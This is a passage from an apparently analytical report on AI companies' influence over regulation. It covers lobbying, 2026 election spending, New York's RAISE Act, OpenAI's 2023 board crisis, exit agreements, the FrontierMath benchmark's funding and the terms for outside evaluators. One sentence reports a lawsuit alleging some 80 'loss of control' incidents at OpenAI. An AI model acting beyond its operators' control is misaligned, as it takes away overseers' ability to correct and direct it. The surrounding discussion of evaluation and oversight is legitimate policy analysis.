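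*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles published between 2023 and 2025 for 27 patterns of corporate capture, drawn from earlier research and media reports. The articles covered four events: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The paper found 249 instances. The most common were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or harmful, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and cases in which companies broke or stretched laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

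The method over-represents influence that takes place in public. Journalists report executives' speeches at summits, while a private meeting that changes a clause may never reach a newspaper. The count also gives a slogan the same weight as a successful campaign to weaken a law. A company that breaks copyright law may do real harm, but that alone does not change any official's decision.

Neither study measures an effect on policy. That would require estimating what lawmakers would have done without the companies. One way is to find companies that gained or lost access to lawmakers for unrelated reasons, much as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied lobbyists whose former employer left the Senate.

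### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once that year. Many worked for hospitals, banks, media companies or defence firms, so these totals include much more than AI developers' own lobbying.

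Meta, which builds AI models but earns its money from social media, spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far less, but their spending has grown quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and OpenAI almost twice as much. Later figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's second-quarter figure is the half-year total in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) minus its first-quarter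 spending.

| Federal lobbying in 2026, $ million | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | about 1.9 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Infobae added up the three companies' filings for the same quarter and got only $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two under the definition in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare,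 but they do not explain the $1.7 million difference between the two totals.

The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. Anthropic's included children's safety online, export controls and a bill to make data-centre companies bear electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI's included security tests for its most advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Companies need not say in a filing whether they wanted a bill passed, changed or stopped, so the same entry could describe a request for stricter rules or weaker ones.

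*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* says that the government has rewarded the big spenders, citing federal support for data centres and the end of a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Both decisions helped large companies. But the administration had its own reasons for them, including economic growth and trade, and the timing alone cannot show that lobbying changed the outcome.

Comparing only lobbying spending and results can be misleading. Anthropic's lobbying rose steeply in the same months in which it fought the Pentagon, lost permission to offer Fable 5 and received a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission. The company probably hired lobbyists because it was in trouble, but the comparison might suggest that lobbying had harmed it.

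### Two networks with opposite aims

Companies and their executives spent much more on the elections of November 2026. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published that September by Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on political money, counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

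The Campaign Legal Center argues that a very small group of donors is drowning out the public, and that companies tend to get the policies they pay for. It notes that 70 per cent of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed AI data centres in their own area. The size of the gifts supports the first claim well, but the second requires evidence that the money changed what legislators did, and the donors did not all want the same policy.

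The first large network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation. By June 2026 it had $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group. Its rival, Public First, started a few months later and supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave that side $20 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later added $1 million of his own.

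Both companies say that the networks are independent of them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition restricts that money but has less effect on the network as a whole, because a group that uses it for research or advocacy can then spend more of its other gifts on campaigning.

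Most of the advertisements did not mention AI. One praised a Utah congresswoman for her loyalty to President Trump, and another praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Voters therefore had no chance to judge the donors' views on AI, but the candidates could easily find out who had helped them. Al Olszewski blamed his loss in a Republican primary in Montana on $877,000 in advertisements from an OpenAI-linked super PAC, though his 30-point margin of defeat suggests he might have lost anyway.

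Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Alex Bores loses a primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other, except in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Congress, but lost the June primary to another assembly member, Micah Lasher.

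Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million in his favour, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge's count of federal records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, more than two fifths of what the networks spent on primaries. The attacks called Bores untrustworthy and cited the support he received in 2022 from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. His supporters advertised the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him.

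One race isn't enough to tell whether AI money can end a career, though many people described the result as proof that it can. The side supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him and lost, in a field that also included a member of the Kennedy family and a well-known critic of Trump. Bores might have lost even without outside spending, or he might have won if neither network had taken an interest, because the support made him look like one AI company's candidate.

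The effect on other legislators could matter more than the seat itself. Anyone who considers sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it may bring millions of dollars of hostile advertisements. The threat can work without the network repeating the attack, much as the ruler's counter-offer in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues works without being used. If a legislator drops a bill out of fear, there is no vote to study or gift to report.

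The attack also hurt the network behind it. NDTV Profit reports that the attack mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million after heavy pushback from OpenAI employees. The network's only named Democratic donor, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

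### The November results

After the primaries, both networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The 5 per cent figure excludes the last days of the campaign, when a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future put millions into a Senate race in South Carolina.

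| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending, 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own spending total. Leading the Future had 85 per cent of its candidates elected, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without help.

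*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing likely winners can inflate a group's success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, told a newsletter that it had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Small gifts to candidates who are sure to win reward loyal members and may buy a hearing, but they are not evidence of a group's power to change who holds office.

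By the day after the vote, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the losing money came from cryptocurrency, including $64 million in one Ohio Senate race, so the totals show less about AI companies than the headline suggests. The clearest defeat for AI money was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts the network's late spending on her at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million.

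Public First could cite the election to the House of Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws. Its co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates what his side's money achieved. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Democrats would probably have gained seats even if no AI company had spent anything.

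AI itself became an election issue. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. If he is right, the spending bought less protection than the donors hoped.

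Campaign spending did not always win agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal "guardrails". A super PAC can't sue a politician who changes his mind, and after the election it has no monthly payments to stop, as Montesinos had.

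### Why a losing side may still get its way

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in response to the results that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. In practice, 41 of the 100 senators can normally block a bill, and a president can veto it. Anyone satisfied with present federal law therefore needs to persuade far fewer people than someone who wants to change it, an advantage that win rates don't measure.

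However, the donors to Leading the Future dislike having to follow different rules in different states, and they need Congress to pass the single federal standard they want. In the summer of 2025, Trump's allies in Congress added a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, Congress took it out at the last minute. Under the same rules, passing a law is harder than blocking one, and the companies' money was not enough to get the ban passed.

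In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An order is easier to obtain than a law, but the next president can withdraw it, and state legislatures may continue to pass laws while the courts decide. The RAISE Act became law eight days after the order.

### What happened to the RAISE Act

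New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it in the new year. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) reports that the governor had requested the changes. The legislature finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

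The following comparison draws on A&O Shearman, National Law Review's *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Privacy Legislation in New York State* (2026), and two legal summaries from Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act* and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Both versions of the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

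| | Signed in December 2025 | Final text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | One that has spent over $100 million on computing | One with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Computing cost of a covered model | Over $100 million, or $5 million if it learned from a larger model | No minimum |
| Harm the law seeks to prevent | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
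| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Higher | Lower |
| Special oversight office | None | One in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |

Only some of the changes favour the industry. The lower penalties clearly do, while the new revenue test helps some companies and burdens others. A start-up that has spent $300 million on computing but sold nothing would have been a large developer under the December version, but is not under the final text. The December version would not have covered a company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a frontier model for $60 million, but the final text does. The lower casualty figure makes the law broader, and an office that can write rules may matter more than any of the thresholds.

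Hochul wanted New York's law to match the one California had recently adopted, so that the two states would set "a unified benchmark". New York still kept its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days. Both chambers had already approved the stronger penalties, but Hochul could veto the bill unless they agreed to weaker ones. A company that wanted to soften the bill therefore had good reason to concentrate on her.

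The RAISE Act is a doubtful case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The table gives mixed evidence on whether the changes hurt the public. The governor requested them and had an innocent explanation for most of them, and Trump's order had just given states a reason to avoid unusual rules. The case would be much stronger if letters or drafts showed that a developer proposed the lower penalties before she did. Without such evidence, the Act does not meet the standard.

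If companies had weakened California's text, New York would have copied the weaker provisions even without any lobbying in New York. To detect this influence, an investigator would have to trace each provision back to its first draft, including those that nobody in New York had argued about.

According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI thinks that only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws such as New York's and California's. Anyone who accuses "the industry" of writing or gutting the RAISE Act would therefore need to specify which part of the industry they mean.

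### Who is trying to capture whom?

Critics accuse AI companies of buying weak rules, and also of seeking strict ones that would shut out their rivals. Both charges can be true, because different companies want different rules.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". His complaint is understandable given the largest companies' lobbying and Leading the Future's early lead, but Public First reported more election spending than Leading the Future. Much of the money on the side of regulation comes from another AI company, which is awkward for people who want both stricter rules and less corporate influence.

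The companies and their allies reply that nobody can write sensible rules without them. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Nathan Leamer, whose group is affiliated with Leading the Future, calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees that governments lack the expertise, but says campaign finance and the revolving door have damaged the trust that governments and companies need to cooperate. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project accepts that officials should collect information from companies, but doesn't want companies to write the rules that govern them.

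Leamer's argument justifies asking the companies what they know, but not running $8 million of advertisements against a legislator, most of which contained no information about how AI works. Hauser's distinction is sound but hard to apply, because choosing which facts to supply can shape a rule as much as drafting it does.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, made the opposite charge in September 2026. Amodei had just published an essay urging leading developers to slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match the offer on evaluators. Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. He also disputed the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. He wrote that if the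 companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Erick Erickson set out the case at greater length in a column for Townhall. An audit costs roughly the same whatever a company earns, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Erickson also notes that the essay calls for audits and transparency but does not mention liability for harm, which would cost large companies more. He says at the end that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote almost all of the column after he asked it to draw the points together. Claude's authorship does not give the conclusion any more authority than the facts it cites.

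Some of those points are fair. Amodei did write that government mediation between the companies would help for antitrust reasons, and OpenAI's filings show that it lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. An agreement among leading firms to slow down could protect both the public from a dangerous model and the firms from competition. Its effect would depend largely on whether it bound companies that had no part in drafting it, and on whether they could still catch up.

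The argument about fixed costs is weaker for laws like New York's. Under a revenue threshold of $500 million, the $5 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered 1 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up would not need one. A company that only wanted to burden small rivals would have little reason to support such a threshold. Erickson names Meta as the most exposed competitor because it releases models that anyone can download, but by his figures Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford an audit. Only a rule that restricted the release of such models would put it at a serious disadvantage.

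In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), Timothy Carney argues that even "capture" gives the government too much credit, because big business created these regulations and has no need to capture them. The blueprint for AI regulation that Altman published in April 2026 fits this account. The RAISE Act fits it less well, since a state legislator sponsored it and investors in OpenAI spent money to defeat him.

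Accusing others of regulatory capture can itself be a way of lobbying. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who warn of capture when it suits them, including Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders have been among Leading the Future's largest donors. They also note that most people who discuss AI use the term only in Stigler's sense, for strict rules that keep competitors out. Under that definition, persuading lawmakers to pass no rules doesn't count as capture, and the remedy for capture is always less regulation.

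The warning may be true even if the speaker has an interest in it, since Stigler's examples of protected industries were often real. But a company that opposes a rule should face as much suspicion as one that supports it. Anthropic gains if customers and officials regard it as the responsible developer, and it can afford the audits it recommends, while Leading the Future's donors gain if no one requires audits.

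## How are employees, directors and outside experts won over?

Employees and directors can restrain an AI company without any new law, because the employees do its work and the directors choose its chief executive. Many of them stand to become rich if the company succeeds.

### How shares tie staff to a project

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar claims on the company's value. A new employee usually receives a grant that vests, or becomes hers, in stages over about four years, with nothing vesting in the first year. While the company is private, she can generally sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale.

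Suppose an engineer has worked at such a company for two years and holds $1 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones. She thinks the company's next model is unsafe and says so in public. If the company dismisses her, she loses the unvested million. If it keeps her but delays the model, and the company's value falls by 10 per cent, she loses $200,000. These sums matter even if nobody threatens her, and she may find the case for release more convincing than she would without the shares.

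If she had already sold her vested shares, the same delay would cost her only $100,000. Staff therefore have the most reason to protect the share price just before they sell. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026. A listing could eventually leave its staff freer to object, but newly public companies usually bar employees from selling shares for the first few months.

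### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were waiting for a share sale when its directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and most directors held no shares.

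Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned in protest. OpenAI's rules allowed both removals, but the directors had little to offer the people who kept the company running.

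| Party | Formal power | What it could withhold or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Could dismiss and appoint the chief executive | Little that staff or investors needed |
| Employees | None over the board | Their labour and their knowledge of how to build the models |
| Microsoft | No seat or vote on the board | Computing capacity, part of a promised investment of about $13 billion, and jobs for people who left |
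| Buyers of employees' shares | None | Cash for the staff |

When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. The same day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Eventually more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

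An employee who resigned alone would have given up her pay and shares without changing anything. But the employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them, and a Microsoft executive added that it would match their pay. They would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving together, which made their threat believable. Microsoft helped a coalition form by making the same offer to everyone.

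After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four remaining directors still supported dismissing Altman, but they would soon have governed a company with almost no staff. Late on 21 November they agreed to bring him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The share sale later went ahead.

### Money, loyalty or fear of collapse

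The pending sale gave staff an obvious reason to want Altman back, but many also trusted him and admired what the company had achieved under him. The directors had dismissed him without telling even the staff why, and had appointed two interim chief executives in three days, so an employee with no shares might also have concluded that the board was incompetent.

Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, publicly called on OpenAI's board to resign. Six months later he left the company, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His case suggests that someone who cared a great deal about safety and was willing to give up the job could still side with Altman that week.

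In a 2024 interview, Toner said staff had been told that either Altman would return or the company would be destroyed, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. She was a party to the dispute, but her account fits the way the letter spread. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing to sign could no longer save the board and might mark an employee as disloyal.

Over nine in ten staff signed, so comparing those who had many shares with those who had few would reveal little about whether the shares influenced them. The effect of Microsoft's offer is easier to assess than anyone's motives. Without it, the staff could have been just as angry, but many could not have afforded to leave.

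The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety. The full report remains private, so outsiders still can't judge whether Altman had been candid.

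### The exit agreements

OpenAI also used employees' shares to keep them quiet after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise it or to mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from later share sales, which would leave them unable to sell their shares.

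Unvested shares give current staff a reason to keep quiet, but employees lose them when they resign. The exit agreements extended the pressure to former employees, who knew most about the company and no longer had jobs there to protect. The agreements were also hard for journalists to discover, because people who had signed them could not explain why they would not talk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left in April 2024 without signing a promise not to criticise the company. He believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause that let OpenAI take back vested shares, and that the company had never taken back anyone's. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI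 released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their vested shares.

Even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never cancelled any shares, the threat of doing so still got people to sign the exit agreements. The agreements collapsed once the public knew about them, partly because OpenAI needed to hire more researchers, who could now read what they would have to sign when they left.

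### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost control of the business. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the attorneys general of those states supervise charities there, so either could have gone to court to stop the plan.

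Two groups of critics pressed the two attorneys general to act. Former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked them to keep the nonprofit in control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities and community groups, was more concerned that the public receive the full value of the nonprofit's assets. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general.

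Both attorneys general let a revised plan proceed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The conditions included the following:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns.
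- A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of important changes in how OpenAI is governed.

This was a compromise by the definition used here, because the plan changed in response to the objection. Its value is harder to judge. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they largely supervised themselves. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but the old board used a similar power in 2023 and failed because staff and investors refused to accept the result. The committee's power to stop a release may be more useful, because the committee can block one model without dismissing anybody.

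### Did the critics stay together?

The two groups of critics wanted different things, so OpenAI might have split them by giving one what it asked for. In July 2025 the company announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, including some like those that belonged to EyesOnOpenAI. During a lawsuit with Elon Musk, it also subpoenaed several critics to find out whether he had funded them. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than people had realised.

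Members of both groups still criticised the final terms, so the offers and the legal pressure do not seem to have broken up either group. But the critics had no vote and depended on the two attorneys general, much as the residents of Prince William Sound depended on the state and the courts. They could not stop the attorneys general from settling for less than the critics wanted.

California's attorney general remained willing to challenge OpenAI after settling with it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he sued the company in November 2026, alleging some 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An official who negotiates conditions with a company can still accuse it of misconduct later, as long as he gives up no powers and owes it nothing.

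Critics also disagreed about whether to leave a larger coalition. In October 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to accept federal rules for the most advanced models in return for a broad ban on state AI laws. This meant abandoning allies who cared about children's safety or jobs. Ball and Leicht argued that those concerns would soon drown out the safety advocates and that the advocates' bargaining position would only weaken. The publication Transformer replied that voters already wanted regulation, that a broad deal could not get through the Senate, and that advocates who betrayed their allies would have no allies in the next fight. It favored a narrow deal that replaced state law only on subjects the new federal rules would cover.

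One group would get something now but lose the allies it would need to enforce the bargain later, as with the ruler's counter-offer in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Whether it should accept depends on how much it expects to need those allies, and AI policy will probably require many laws.

### Shareholders who ask for restraint

People who own shares still sometimes speak out. In July 2026 employees of AI companies asked for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the companies then endorsed. OpenAI's staff had also helped persuade Brockman to withhold his second gift to Leading the Future. Some people give up the money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall notes that he had worked there for four months at most, so on the usual schedule none of his shares would have vested.

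Staff can risk less by supporting a slowdown if it binds every developer. If the engineer's company alone delays a model, competitors take its customers and her shares lose value, but if every company delays, hers keeps its place and she may lose little. A joint slowdown could even raise the value of her shares by protecting today's leading companies, as in the cartel David Sacks warned about. An employee's support for general restraint is therefore weaker evidence of her independence than an objection to her own employer's next release would be.

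The companies' endorsement could mean that the staff persuaded them, or that they found the request harmless. One test is what they did next. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. According to Scripps News, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Several months of support for restraint had therefore not yet produced a visible slowdown. This does not show bad faith, because the figure mostly reflects work done before the letter could have had much effect.

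### Hiring the critics

Academics, nonprofit researchers and other outside experts supply evidence that lawmakers and regulators rarely have time to gather themselves. A company can weaken this check by hiring them. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists several who moved in the first half of 2026. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic posts for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and two philosophers joined DeepMind. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

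Hashim writes that the median US professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks access may tempt academics more than pay. Ball himself argued that decisions made inside the companies will matter more than most people realise, and that people have to go inside to see them.

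Experts who join an AI developer may be right to go. An economist inside a developer can see data that no university has, and may change decisions she could only have criticised from outside. But the public loses an independent expert. As with the official who went to Comcast, the hiring alone does not prove that money changed anyone's mind. These job offers may have the greatest effect on people who have not moved, because a professor who hopes for one has a reason to soften her next criticism.

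### Grants, computing power and a seat on the board

Experts who keep their university posts may still depend on the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the computer science faculty of the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, and the share was higher when they counted other links such as past employment. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research, which had helped the industry find sympathetic scientists and appear responsible.

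Their figures show how common the academic capture that experts described to Wei and colleagues could be, but not how often it happens. A professor whose students are funded by a company has a reason to avoid certain questions, and no one would know which papers she decided not to write. Technology companies are also natural partners for computer scientists, many of whom study subjects unrelated to regulation. The tobacco comparison is strongest for scholars who advise governments on AI.

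Outside experts who need access to a developer's models depend on that developer, and money cannot easily replace the access. A university that doesn't get one grant can apply for another, but only the developer can let anyone examine an unreleased model. Members of an advisory council are in a similar position, since they hear things that outsiders don't and stop hearing them if they leave. They have bargaining power only when their departure would embarrass the company.

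Funders can also try to buy influence over a company. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported research on AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. It disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings later helped found Anthropic.

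The grant gave Open Philanthropy, which was worried about AI safety, a seat on OpenAI's board. It also gave OpenAI the approval of a funder whose opinion mattered to safety researchers. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. Two years later she voted to dismiss Altman and lost her own seat as a result. Her vote shows that the foundation's role on the board had not made everyone connected with it compliant.

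### FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test that measures its own models. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which existing models scored about 2 per cent. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

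Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it used less computing power than the version behind the original result, and Epoch had updated the problems. The secrecy still did harm, because readers of the original result could not discount it for a conflict of interest they did not know about, and mathematicians who might have refused to take part never had the choice.

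### The promise of employee-like access

METR's early work shows how limited an outside test could be. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its staff examined GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. They lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and the companies had not formally agreed to take the results into account. METR asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

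Amodei's offer of September 2026, which Altman promised to match, went much further. Evaluators would work inside the company and could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Both companies then bargained over what this meant. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one developer at a time.

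Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's position had begun to change. Evaluators had formed their own coalition in September, when more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter demanding control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Shared minimum terms make it harder for a developer to replace a demanding evaluator with a more obliging one. The letter may have helped change Anthropic's position, as may the Reuters report on the talks, published days later.

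On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the companies' statements with details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

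| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | Whatever each agreed study needs, such as unreleased models, source code and training data |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; some can talk only to approved staff |
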